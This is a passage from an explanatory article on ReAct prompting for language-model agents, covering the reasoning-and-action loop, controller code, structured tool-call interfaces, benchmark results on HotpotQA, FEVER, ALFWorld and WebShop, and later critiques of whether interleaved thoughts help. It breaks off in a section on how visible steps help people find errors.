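# ReAct prompting: interleaved reasoning and action, and its effects on trust, debugging and memory

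## What is ReAct, and how does its loop work?

ReAct, from "reason" and "act", is a method for running a language model as an agent. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, issues a command such as a search, and receives the result as text. It repeats this loop until it gives an answer or reaches its step limit. Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced the method in *ReAct* in October 2022 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. They reported gains on several tasks. They also claimed that a person can inspect the written steps, see what the agent based its actions on, and correct the agent.

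A language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating. The prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes a few worked examples of the task, which set the pattern for the output without changing the model's parameters. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also include intermediate steps, so that the model writes out its reasoning before its answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt what they do next.

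### What came before

Chain-of-thought prompting, which dates from early 2022, improved large models' performance on arithmetic and commonsense problems, but the models relied only on their own parameters. If a model got a fact wrong early in its reasoning, the error carried through to the answer. Yao and colleagues therefore called such reasoning a "static black box".

Other groups had already connected language models to external tools and environments. WebGPT (2021) operated a web browser to answer complicated questions. It wrote no explicit reasoning between browser commands, and its training relied on human feedback, which is expensive to collect. In SayCan (2022), a language model proposed a robot's next action, and a second model reranked the proposals by how feasible they were given what the robot could see. Inner Monologue (2022) added feedback from the environment to the model's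 prompt as text, so the model could use the result of one action to choose the next.

Yao and colleagues credit Inner Monologue with the first closed loop of this kind and say that ReAct builds on it. They object that its "monologue" covers only the state of the environment and what the agent must still do to reach its goal. Their fairly narrow addition is to let the model write any kind of reasoning in the same stream of text as its commands and their results. For example, it can set out a plan, state that lamps usually stand on desks, or note that a search has failed and try another wording.

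### The formal idea

At step t an agent has received an observation oₜ and must choose an action aₜ from the set A of actions that its environment accepts. It follows a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a rule that gives the probability of each action in a given context. The context is the whole record up to that point:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Choosing the action aₜ from the context cₜ is difficult when the right action depends on a long inference from that context. An agent that can only choose from A has to make the inference without writing out any intermediate steps. In one of the paper's examples, an agent playing a household game failed to infer from its context that a sink held no pepper shaker, and kept issuing commands that could not succeed.

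ReAct enlarges the set of actions to

Â = A ∪ L

where L is the space of language. An item from L is a thought. A command from A goes out to the environment and brings back an observation, so the context grows by two items. A thought goes nowhere and brings nothing back, and the context grows by the thought alone:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

A thought adds no information from the outside world, because everything in it comes from the context and the model's parameters. It helps because an intermediate conclusion, once written, becomes part of the text from which the model computes every later token, so the next action needs only a short inference instead of a long one. In *ReAct*, a blog post that accompanied the paper, Yao and Cao (2022) describe reasoning traces as affecting the model's internal state. The formula is more exact, since a thought changes the context and not the parameters.

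Under this definition, an agent that can choose only from A is using the older method of act-only prompting, and a model that stays within L until it gives its answer is using another older method, chain-of-thought. For comparison with ReAct, Yao and colleagues made act-only prompts by deleting the thoughts from their ReAct examples, and chain-of-thought prompts by deleting the actions and observations.

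Because L, the set of all possible sentences, has no limit, an agent that started from nothing could hardly learn which sentences are worth writing before acting. Yao and colleagues therefore started from a model that already had a strong command of language, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters. They left its parameters frozen and gave it handwritten examples, in which annotators recorded their thoughts alongside their actions. Six examples were enough for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and three were enough for FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. Adding more examples did not improve the results.

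### Dense and sparse thoughts

How often the agent should stop to think depends on the task. For HotpotQA and FEVER, the examples place a thought before every action, which Yao and colleagues call dense. The agent uses each thought for a small step, such as breaking the question into parts, pulling a fact out of a search result, comparing two dates, rewording a search that found nothing, or stating the answer.

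Some tasks are too long for a thought before every action. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, a single task can involve more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps, so constant thoughts would add little but length. The examples for ALFWorld therefore contain sparse thoughts, and the model chooses when to write one. In one example from the paper's accompanying code, *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023), the agent has to put a spray bottle on a toilet. It first writes a thought that lists the likely places and proposes to check them one by one, starting with a cabinet. It then issues four commands without writing another thought. Once it has found the bottle, it writes a second thought saying that the bottle must now go to the toilet, and completes the task with two more commands.

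The game code departs slightly from the formula. The program alternates between commands and replies, so when the model writes a line starting with "think:", the code fills in "OK." as the reply. The agent still learns nothing about the household from a thought, but the thought uses up one of the 49 steps available for the task.

### The controller, step by step

A language model only produces text, so an ordinary program, the controller, does everything else. Van Duijn and colleagues call this program the harness and define an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The central loop in Yao's code for HotpotQA is about thirty lines long and runs as follows.

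1. The controller builds a prompt from an instruction that describes the three permitted actions, the six worked examples and the new question.
2. It adds the label "Thought 1:" to the end and calls the model, with the setting that generation stops if the model begins a line with "Observation 1:".
3. It splits the returned text at the label "Action 1:" into a thought and an action. If the split fails, it keeps the first line as the thought, adds the action label itself and calls the model again for the action alone.
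4. It passes the action to a small program that queries Wikipedia.
5. It appends the thought, the action and the resulting observation to the prompt.
6. It moves on to the label "Thought 2:" and repeats the cycle, until the model issues the finish command or seven steps have gone by. If no answer has come by then, the controller submits an empty one.

The loop would not work without the stop setting in the second item or some substitute. A language model continues text, and the examples in the prompt are full of observations, so without a stop the model would write the next observation itself and make up its own search result. This happened in a simple version of the loop from March 2023, described in Willison's *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*. Willison used no stop setting and instead instructed the model to write "PAUSE" after each action. When he asked whether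 he had been to Madagascar, his program searched his blog and returned a passage about a museum there that he had added to a website. The model then wrote a second "Observation" line, which no tool had produced, saying that he had visited the museum, and answered yes based on that line.

For HotpotQA and FEVER, the model has three actions. search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia article with that name or, if there is no such article, up to five similar titles. lookup[string] works like the find function in a browser and returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the string. finish[answer] ends the task. Yao and colleagues deliberately made these tools much weaker than the retrieval systems of the time, so that the model would have to reason explicitly to find the right page. Any other command returns "Invalid action", and this reply also enters the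 context, so the model may do better at the next step.

ReAct was limited to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, but longer runs seldom helped. Of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% took seven steps on HotpotQA and only 1.33% took five on FEVER. In one of Yao and colleagues' variants, if ReAct had not answered within the limit, the system fell back on chain-of-thought, sampled 21 separate lines of reasoning and took the majority answer.

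Each call to the model is stateless, so it carries over nothing from earlier calls except what the controller puts in the prompt. Yao's code therefore resends the instruction, the examples, the question and the whole trajectory so far at every step.

### A worked example

Suppose the question is: "From which town did the designer of the Velm Bridge come?" The bridge, the people and the places here are all invented. The question takes two hops, from the bridge to its designer and from the designer to a town. A ReAct agent with the three Wikipedia actions might produce this trajectory:

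| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find who designed the Velm Bridge, then find that person's home town. | search[Velm Bridge] | The Velm Bridge is a steel arch bridge. It crosses the River Velm at Sarn. It opened in 1931. It carries one road and two footpaths. Its main span measures 140 metres. |
| 2 | These sentences do not name the designer. I can look up "designed". | lookup[designed] | (Result 1 / 1) Korsten designed the bridge after a flood destroyed the ferry landing. |
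| 3 | The designer is Korsten. I need to search Korsten and find the home town. | search[Korsten] | Could not find Korsten. Similar: ['Ada Korsten', 'Korsten Island', 'Korsten railway station']. |
| 4 | A bridge designer is a person, so I should search Ada Korsten. | search[Ada Korsten] | Ada Korsten (1894–1967) was a civil engineer from Ostrey. She designed eleven bridges. The Velm Bridge was her first. She taught in Sarn from 1946. Her papers are in the town archive. |
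| 5 | Ada Korsten designed the Velm Bridge and came from Ostrey, so the answer is Ostrey. | finish[Ostrey] | Episode finished, reward = 1 |

The model wrote the thoughts and the actions, and the Wikipedia program supplied the observations. The "reward" in the last line shows that the answer matched the reference answer. If every reply split cleanly into a thought and an action, the run took five calls to the model. For the third call, the controller sent the instruction, the six examples, the question, all the text of steps 1 and 2, and the label "Thought 3:".

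Without the thoughts, the table would show act-only prompting. The model might well issue the same commands, but before each one it would have to infer from the raw results, rather than read in an earlier thought, that Korsten is the person it is looking for and that it still needs a home town. If the table contained only the thoughts, it would show chain-of-thought prompting, and the model could only guess about a bridge that appears nowhere in its training data.

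The thought in step 4 is a common-sense guess, which the observation happens to support because the article mentions the Velm Bridge. If the article hadn't mentioned the bridge, the model could still have written exactly the same fifth thought, and it would have sounded just as convincing.

### From typed labels to structured tool calls

The loop does not depend on the words "Thought" and "Action", and these typed labels were its most fragile part. An early version of LangChain, a software library for building agents, read the last line of the model's output and looked for a name followed by square brackets. It raised an error if an action line did not fit that pattern, so a small change in how the model formatted a command could stop the whole run.

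Since then, providers have trained models to reason and call tools, and have built the exchange into their programming interfaces, so developers no longer have to teach the format by example. According to IBM, a ReAct agent doesn't strictly need the original style of prompt, although most still use it or take inspiration from it.

Anthropic's interface for its Claude models is a 2026 example of this. The developer describes the available tools in advance. The model replies with a list of typed blocks instead of one string: a thinking block contains reasoning, a "tool_use" block names a tool and gives its inputs in separate fields, and a text block contains words meant for the user. The reply also includes a stop reason. In Anthropic's sample code, as long as the stop reason is "tool_use", the controller runs every tool the model requested, sends back the results and calls the model again.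 AWS's *Anthropic Claude tool use* explains that the model only requests a tool and the developer's own program runs it, which is the same division of labour as in 2022.

| Part of the loop | Yao's code for HotpotQA | Anthropic's interface, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Text after the label "Thought 1:" | A thinking block |
| Action | Text after the label "Action 1:", such as search[Velm Bridge] | A "tool_use" block with a tool name and named inputs; one reply can hold several |
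| Observation | Text that the controller adds after "Observation 1:" | A "tool_result" block that the controller sends back |
| Cue to run the action | The model reaches the stop string | The stop reason "tool_use" |
| End of the loop | finish[answer], or the step limit | Any other stop reason, normally with the answer in a text block |

Models with these parts did not always follow the full ReAct pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, reasoned before it requested a tool but, according to an Anthropic notebook, did not think again until after the user's next message, even when the tool's result came back. A run of several tool calls therefore had reasoning only at the start, which is closer to planning everything in advance than to thinking again after each observation. Later models can reason between tool calls, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking.

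The choice between dense and sparse thoughts has also moved from the prompt to the model. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models no longer let developers set a fixed budget of thinking tokens. They offer only adaptive thinking, in which the developer sets a general level of effort and the model decides when and how much to reason. This resembles the sparse thoughts of ALFWorld, except that training now shapes when the model thinks, instead of a pair of handwritten examples.

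Some models still allow act-only steps, in which the model calls a tool without reasoning first. When a developer forces one of these models to call a tool, its reply starts with the tool call and contains no thinking, according to Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the 5.1 versions of Fable and Mythos return an error for requests that force a tool call.

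With the structured form, developers can no longer edit the agent's thoughts as they could with the old prompt. In 2022 the whole trajectory was editable text, and Yao and colleagues rescued a failing ALFWorld run by rewriting two of the agent's thoughts. Anthropic requires the controller to return each thinking block complete and unmodified along with the tool result, and signs the blocks to tie them to the preceding conversation. With Claude Mythos Preview, the interface omits the thinking text from the reply by default.

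## Does writing thoughts between actions improve results?

In 2022 Yao and colleagues tested one model on four tasks, with and without thoughts. Thoughts raised the score on all four, by about 2 points on two question-answering tasks and by about 10 and 26 points on two interactive ones. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) repeated the interactive tests on newer models and found that some did better without any thoughts. Other experiments from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results, depending on the model, the task and what the thoughts contained.

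### The original results

The main figures from 2022 all come from PaLM-540B, which Google has since retired. On HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer. On FEVER, they measured how often the model correctly labelled a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

| Method (PaLM-540B, 2022) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
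|---|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning or search | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, majority of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then chain-of-thought majority | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Chain-of-thought majority first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best systems trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct beat act-only prompting by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. The HotpotQA margin is smaller than the difference between two ReAct runs with the same model. A separate run on 500 HotpotQA questions scored 29.4, which is 2 points higher than the run in this comparison.

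On HotpotQA, ReAct also scored below chain-of-thought, and even below asking for the answer with no reasoning or search. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the fixed cycle of thought, action and observation, which gave the model less freedom in how it reasoned, and to searches that returned nothing useful, which often disrupted its reasoning. Searching helped more on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail. ReAct scored 4.6 points higher than chain-of-thought there.

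The best scores came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over chain-of-thought answers. One version starts with ReAct and uses the majority answer if ReAct runs out of steps. The other samples several chain-of-thought answers first and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets fewer than half the votes. A split vote suggests that the model cannot answer reliably from its parameters alone, so a search is worthwhile. Both combinations needed only three to five samples to match the score that majority voting alone reached with 21.

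Thoughts made a much larger difference in ALFWorld, the household game. For each of six task types, Yao and colleagues annotated three example games and made six prompts, each with a different ordered pair of the examples. They tested the prompts on 134 new games. The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games, the average one 57% and the worst 48%. The best act-only prompt, made from the same examples, solved 45%. BUTLER, an older agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert games per task type, solved 37% in the best of its eight runs. Without thoughts, PaLM tended to lose track of the state of the household or fail to break the goal into smaller ones.

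The best act-only scores on the six task types average 64%, compared with 75% for ReAct. The act-only average is far above the 45% that the best act-only prompt achieved overall, probably because each score comes from whichever prompt did best on that type, and no single act-only prompt did well on all of them. If so, much of ReAct's overall lead came from being less sensitive to the choice of examples. Neither method scored above 41% on the type that requires moving two objects.

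WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to buy something that fits an instruction, such as a nightstand with a nickel finish for less than $140. ReAct bought a product that met every requirement for 40.0% of 500 instructions, compared with 30.1% for act-only prompting. A model trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions succeeded on 29.1%, and expert humans on 59.6%. The gap was smaller for the share of requested attributes that each purchase had, which averaged 66.6% for ReAct and 62.3% for act-only. The thoughts therefore seem to have helped mostly with meeting the last requirement.

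#### What kind of thought helped

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. They rewrote the thoughts in their ALFWorld examples in the narrower style of Inner Monologue, the earlier robot system. The rewritten thoughts were frequent but were limited to breaking down the current goal and naming the current subgoal. They did not include when a subgoal was complete, what the next one should be, or where an object might be according to common sense.

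The best prompt with restricted thoughts solved 53% of the games, against 71% for the best ReAct prompt. ReAct did better on every task type except cleaning objects, which was one of six. The agents with restricted thoughts often misjudged whether they had finished a subgoal, and many struggled to work out where to look for an object. The experiment changed both the content and the frequency of the thoughts, so it can't show how much each change affected the results. The best prompt with restricted thoughts still scored 8 percentage points higher than the best act-only prompt.

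#### Training on trajectories

Smaller models did poorly when they had to learn ReAct from a prompt. On PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, it was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned both models, adjusting their parameters by training them to reproduce all the thoughts, actions and observations in 3,000 trajectories where ReAct had reached the right answer. They prepared training data for the other methods in the same way.

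After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four methods. Fine-tuned ReAct on PaLM-8B beat every prompting method on PaLM-62B, and on PaLM-62B it beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B. Fine-tuned act-only models also did far better than models fine-tuned to answer without searching. Yao and colleagues explain that training on answers alone teaches a model to memorise facts, some invented, while training on searches teaches it to look facts up. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to search, whether or not the models also wrote thoughts.

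"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" also reports results for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. With ReAct prompting, GPT-3 scored 30.8% on the 500 HotpotQA questions and 78.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 29.4% and 70.9% for PaLM. The method evidently worked on a second model, but the paper gives no act-only scores for GPT-3, so these results don't show how much the thoughts contributed.

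### Moving, replacing and scrambling the thoughts

Bhambri and colleagues used Yao's code for ALFWorld and WebShop and changed only the worked examples in the prompt. If ReAct succeeded because of the thoughts between actions, moving those thoughts or removing their content should have lowered the score.

They made these changes to the thoughts:

- They gathered all the thoughts of an example into one long thought before the first action, and took out details that the agent could not have known at that point. In a further version they also replaced the names of objects and places with phrases such as "the object".
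- They replaced every thought with a placebo, which told the agent to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- They reversed the order of the sentences within the thoughts.
- They added two failed actions to each example, with the game's reply "Nothing happens." In a further version, a thought after each failure explained what had gone wrong.

In other variations, Bhambri and colleagues kept the thoughts but made the examples less like the task. They replaced object names with synonyms, changed the goal location and added pointless moves, showed only the shortest possible solution, or took one or both examples from a different task type.

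The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games that each model solved. The two GPT-3.5 models played 134 games, and Claude 3 Opus and the two versions of GPT-4 played 60.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 34.3 | 44 | – | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Thoughts at the front | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 40.0 | 50 |
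| Thoughts at the front, no names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 46.6 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Reordered thoughts | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 60 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions with explanations | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50 |
| New goal location, pointless moves | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
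| Shortest solutions | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One example of every task type | 32 | too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50 |
| One of two examples from another type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20 | 60 |
| Both examples from another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the front raised the scores of all four OpenAI models, with GPT-3.5-Turbo rising from 27.6% to 46.6%. Only Claude 3 Opus did worse, and the drop was slight. This suggests that interleaving thoughts with actions was not what made ReAct work in ALFWorld.

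The result isn't evidence against reasoning before acting, because an agent with all its thoughts at the start still writes a plan. Three of the four models with an act-only score did better with the plan than without it. The exception is GPT-4-0613, which solved 70.0% of the games with act-only examples, 40.0% with a plan at the start and 26.7% with ReAct.

ALFWorld also suits planning in advance. The household changes only when the agent acts, so a plan to check likely places one by one stays valid. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that their front-loaded version would not be possible in an environment that changes by itself.

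In one game from their appendix, an agent had to put a pencil on a shelf. With ReAct examples, it found the pencil, saw that the first shelf was empty and wrote that it needed another shelf. It saw a mug on the next shelf and wrote that it needed an empty one. It wrote several more similar thoughts and failed. With a single plan at the start, the agent completed the task. Each thought also uses a step, so an agent that keeps thinking has fewer left for actions.

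#### Did the content of the thoughts matter?

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts had little influence. The placebo results support this for three of the five models, since GPT-3.5-Turbo and both versions of GPT-4 did somewhat better with the placebo than with ReAct's real thoughts. But the real thoughts didn't seem to help these models much anyway. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-0613 did better with act-only examples than with ReAct, and GPT-4-0314 has no act-only score.

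The other two models, GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus, did better with ReAct than with act-only examples. The placebo lowered GPT-3.5-Instruct's score from 50.7% to 41% and Claude 3 Opus's from 56.6% to 30%, both below their act-only scores. So the content of the thoughts did matter for the models that benefited from them.

The "failed actions" row also does not clearly test the effect of content. Bhambri and colleagues describe its examples as weaker guidance than ReAct's, because they show mistakes and give no next step. The prompt in their appendix contains only actions and the game's replies, with no thoughts, so it is act-only prompting with two mistakes added. GPT-4-0613 scored 60% with these examples, close to its 70% with plain act-only examples.

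Bhambri and colleagues also checked whether the agents followed their own thoughts. Of the actions that came straight after a thought, 40% were invalid in the game with GPT-3.5-Instruct, about 80% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% with Claude 3 Haiku, so a sensible thought did not guarantee a valid action. The paper gives no matching rate for actions without a thought before them, so we can't tell whether thinking made invalid actions more or less common. Haiku's rate is also weak evidence about the effect of thoughts, because that model could not produce correctly formatted commands for any game.

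#### Dependence on similar examples

Success rates dropped most when both examples came from a different task type, with every model solving between 0% and 6.6% of the games. Bhambri and colleagues infer that the models were copying the pattern of the nearest example rather than reasoning about the household.

A simpler cause of part of the collapse is that the prompt doesn't list the commands, so the agent has to learn them from the examples. In this test, an agent that had to heat an object was given two examples of putting an object somewhere. Neither needed the heating command, so the agent had to guess it, as a person with the same prompt would have.

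Two smaller tests on GPT-3.5-Instruct are better evidence that the model depended on examples similar to the task, because missing commands cannot explain the results. With examples of moving one object, the model's success at moving two fell from 52% to 9%, although moving two only requires repeating the same commands. With examples of heating an object, which also involve picking it up and putting it down, its success at putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0%.

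The problem also occurred outside ReAct. When Bhambri and colleagues put GPT-3.5-Turbo's thoughts at the front and took both examples from another task type, its score fell from 46.6% to 10.4%. They did not test act-only prompting with mismatched examples, but its score would presumably have fallen too.

The synonym test is also flawed. When Bhambri and colleagues replaced names such as "pot" with "saucepan", they also changed letters inside other words. In their printed example, "potato" became "saucepanato" and the command "open" became "oballpointpen". An agent that copied this example would have issued a command that the game does not recognise. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% may therefore be due as much to the broken command as to the synonyms. With the same change, GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus still scored 47.6% and 50%.

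### How much weight the critique can bear

The strongest evidence against ReAct comes from GPT-4-0613, which solved about 42 of 60 games with act-only examples and 16 with ReAct, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The other differences are much smaller. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved about nine more of its 134 games without thoughts, and GPT-3.5-Instruct about nine more with them. Claude 3 Opus solved about eight more of its 60 games with thoughts.

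The error margins that Bhambri and colleagues give are too narrow for the models that played 60 games. Their 95% intervals are as wide as 100 games would produce for every model. For a score near 50% on 60 games, the usual formula gives a margin of about 13 points either side, but their appendix gives 10.

Even GPT-3.5-Instruct's lead with ReAct is uncertain. The first version of *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) reported 44.7% for this model with ReAct. The 2025 version reports 50.7%, although the model's scores with altered thoughts stayed the same. The first version had no act-only results, but its ReAct score would be practically tied with the 44% that the 2025 version reports for act-only prompting.

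Formatting strongly affected the results. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B solved no ALFWorld games under any condition. GPT-4o put explanations before its commands, and the program that read its output didn't accept them. The Claude models also scored 0% until Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time and nothing else. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. A low score may therefore reflect a mismatch between the model's output and the program reading it more than a failure to plan.

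The WebShop results add little because too few purchases succeeded to compare the methods well. No model scored above 9% with any method, whereas PaLM had scored 30.1% with act-only prompting and 40.0% with ReAct. GPT-4-0613 and Claude 3 Opus attempted only 50 purchases each, so GPT-4-0613's lead of 8% to 4% without thoughts is a difference of two purchases. Bhambri and colleagues did not have the original instructions, so they drew a random sample, which they suggest made the examples less similar to the test cases. But the PaLM experiment also covered 500 instructions with a single worked example, so dissimilar examples are unlikely to fully explain the low scores.

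The models Bhambri and colleagues tested all predate 2025. They wrote thoughts because the examples contained thoughts, and stopped when the examples had none. Developers have since trained models to reason without examples, so the finding about copying examples does not transfer directly to these newer models.

Yao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In his 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Yao credits "language and reasoning" with making reinforcement learning work across a wide range of tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. He is arguing for training models to reason, which does not settle whether adding thoughts to a prompt helped in ALFWorld.

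### ALFWorld again, with a different result

In *ReflAct*, also published in May 2025, Kim, Rhee and colleagues made another comparison on ALFWorld. They tested two of OpenAI's GPT-4o models and two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, all from 2024. Two of the four, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, had scored zero in the Arizona study.

| Model | No thoughts (%) | ReAct (%) | ReflAct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 85.1 | 93.3 |
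| GPT-4o-mini | 43.3 | 53.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.6 | 29.1 | 60.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.7 | 81.3 | 83.6 |

GPT-4o scored 76.1% without thoughts, which confirms that its earlier zero came from formatting. All four models scored higher with ReAct than with the version without thoughts, by 7.5 to 27.6 points. Kim and colleagues had no obvious motive to favor ReAct, because they were proposing a rival to it.

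ReflAct, a rival method, also has the agent write before each action but changes what it writes about. In ReAct, the agent typically writes what it has found and what it will do next, whereas in ReflAct it writes where it is, what it has, and how that relates to the goal. For Llama-3.1-8B, this change raised the success rate from 29.1% to 60.5%, which is evidence against the view that the content of thoughts barely matters.

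Kim and colleagues also measured how a thought alters the choice of action. They used entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible actions and low when it concentrates on a few. For a policy π and a context c, the entropy is

H = −Σ π(a | c) log π(a | c)

where the sum runs over all the available actions a. For the ReAct agent, c includes the thought that it has just written. Averaged over 134 games with Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy was 1.23 without thoughts and 0.30 with them. If the logarithm is the natural one, the agent without thoughts was about as undecided as someone choosing evenly among three or four actions, while the agent with thoughts had nearly settled on one.

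Entropy measures how concentrated a model's choice is, but a concentrated choice can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues paused a game in which the agent had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. Without a thought, the model favoured the heating command but gave some probability to other actions. A relevant thought made the right action more likely. When the researchers inserted an incorrect or conflicting thought instead, the model shifted towards inappropriate actions. Once it had a thought, the model relied much less on the rest of its context.

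Writing thoughts can help an agent solve some games and make it fail others. With both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, the agent failed some games only when it wrote thoughts. In one, it had to find a bar of soap. It took a soap bottle out of a cabinet and put it back, then wrote a thought that led it back to the same cabinet to look for the soap. It got stuck in a loop and never finished. Bhambri's agent with the pencil made a similar mistake, acting on a thought that misread what it had just seen.

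### Reasoning on and off in newer models

Few recent experiments repeat the original comparison exactly, because many models now reason by default and call tools through structured interfaces. The closest test is in *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), which examines agents that talk to a user while calling tools on the user's behalf. The researchers added a "think" tool, whose output is a thought in ReAct's sense and is hidden from the user.

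They then forced the agent to use this tool before every step, matching the dense thoughts used for HotpotQA, and ran each setting with three random seeds. They measured how often a single attempt at a task succeeded and how often two independent attempts both succeeded. Forced thinking did not consistently improve results. One plausible reason is that success on these tasks depends partly on what the agent tells the user, who can't see its thoughts.

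Reasoning can also change whether an agent uses its tools at all. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compares agents that act straight from the prompt with agents that reason first. The following figures come from the prompt setting in which agents that didn't reason first called tools most often.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning first (%) | Accuracy with reasoning first (%) | Tool calls without | Tool calls with |
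|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.8 | 51.9 | 1,438 | 841 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.1 | 83.5 | 2,002 | 940 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.0 | 87.3 | 1,787 | 1,326 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4 | 88.6 | 1,797 | 1,306 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 42.4 | 23.2 | 1,288 | 1 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 77.8 | 56.0 | 1,243 | 0 |

The two smallest Qwen3 models, which Alibaba released in 2025, became more accurate when they reasoned first. The two larger ones were about as accurate as before but made roughly a quarter fewer tool calls, which can save time and money. When the Llama models reasoned first, they almost stopped calling tools and so received few of the observations ReAct uses, and their accuracy fell by around 20 points.

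*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) qualitatively analyzes cases where thinking helped or hurt an agent with tools. Without explicit thinking, the agent guessed too early and called the wrong tools. With explicit thinking, it planned a search over several steps, found another route when a tool was unavailable, and kept the question's conditions in its search queries. When thinking hurt, the agent reasoned its way to an answer that it should have checked with a tool.

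*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* also describes agents that relied too heavily on a tool's result and ignored information they already had. Searching can hurt results in other ways, as the HotpotQA scores suggested in 2022. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning with tools was not reliably better than plain chain-of-thought on questions that contained distracting text. They separated the gain from running a tool from the losses caused by formatting the prompt for tools and following the tool-calling protocol. With distracting text, the gain often failed to offset the "tool-use tax", their term for the performance lost to the protocol itself. They recovered part of the loss by adding a small gate while the model was running to limit errors from the protocol.

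Training a model to reason more may create a further problem. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports that stronger reasoning makes models more prone to tool hallucination, in which a model calls a tool that does not exist or does not fit the request. The researchers tested models on requests that needed a tool when none was available, and on requests that came with plausible but irrelevant tools. The correct response in both cases is to make no call, so an agent fails if its reasoning leads it to call a tool.

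## How do the visible steps help people find errors?

Yao and colleagues argued in 2022 that thoughts that don't raise an agent's score may still be worth writing if they show a person where a failed run went wrong. They supported this by reading 200 question-answering trajectories and by editing an agent's thoughts to rescue one household game. A reader can check every thought against the results above it in a run of five or seven steps, but many agents now take 50 steps or more, which makes such checking slow and unreliable. In 2026, one diagnostic tool found the exact step that caused the failure in 52.0% of failed coding runs, and another averaged 34.1% across seven sets of tasks.

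### The argument for visible steps

Yao and colleagues' argument has three premises:

- A reader can tell which information came from the model and which came from outside.
- The thoughts show what each action was based on, so the reader can find the step that went wrong.
- A person can correct the agent by rewriting a thought.

In ReAct, the controller adds every observation itself, so readers can tell outside information from text the model wrote. Chain-of-thought has no observations, so a fact the model remembers looks the same as one it makes up. ReAct's labels remove part of this uncertainty, but they only show whether a sentence came from the model or from a tool. A thought can repeat a search result accurately, distort it or add something from the model's parameters, and readers have to compare it with the earlier observations to find out which. Act-only trajectories label their observations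 the same way, so this benefit comes from using tools and doesn't depend on the thoughts.

The thoughts add a stated reason for each action. In the Velm Bridge example, an act-only log would include the search for Ada Korsten but not the guess behind it, that a bridge designer must be a person. A stated reason helps people diagnose an error only if it reflects what produced the action, and readers can't tell whether it does from the trajectory alone.

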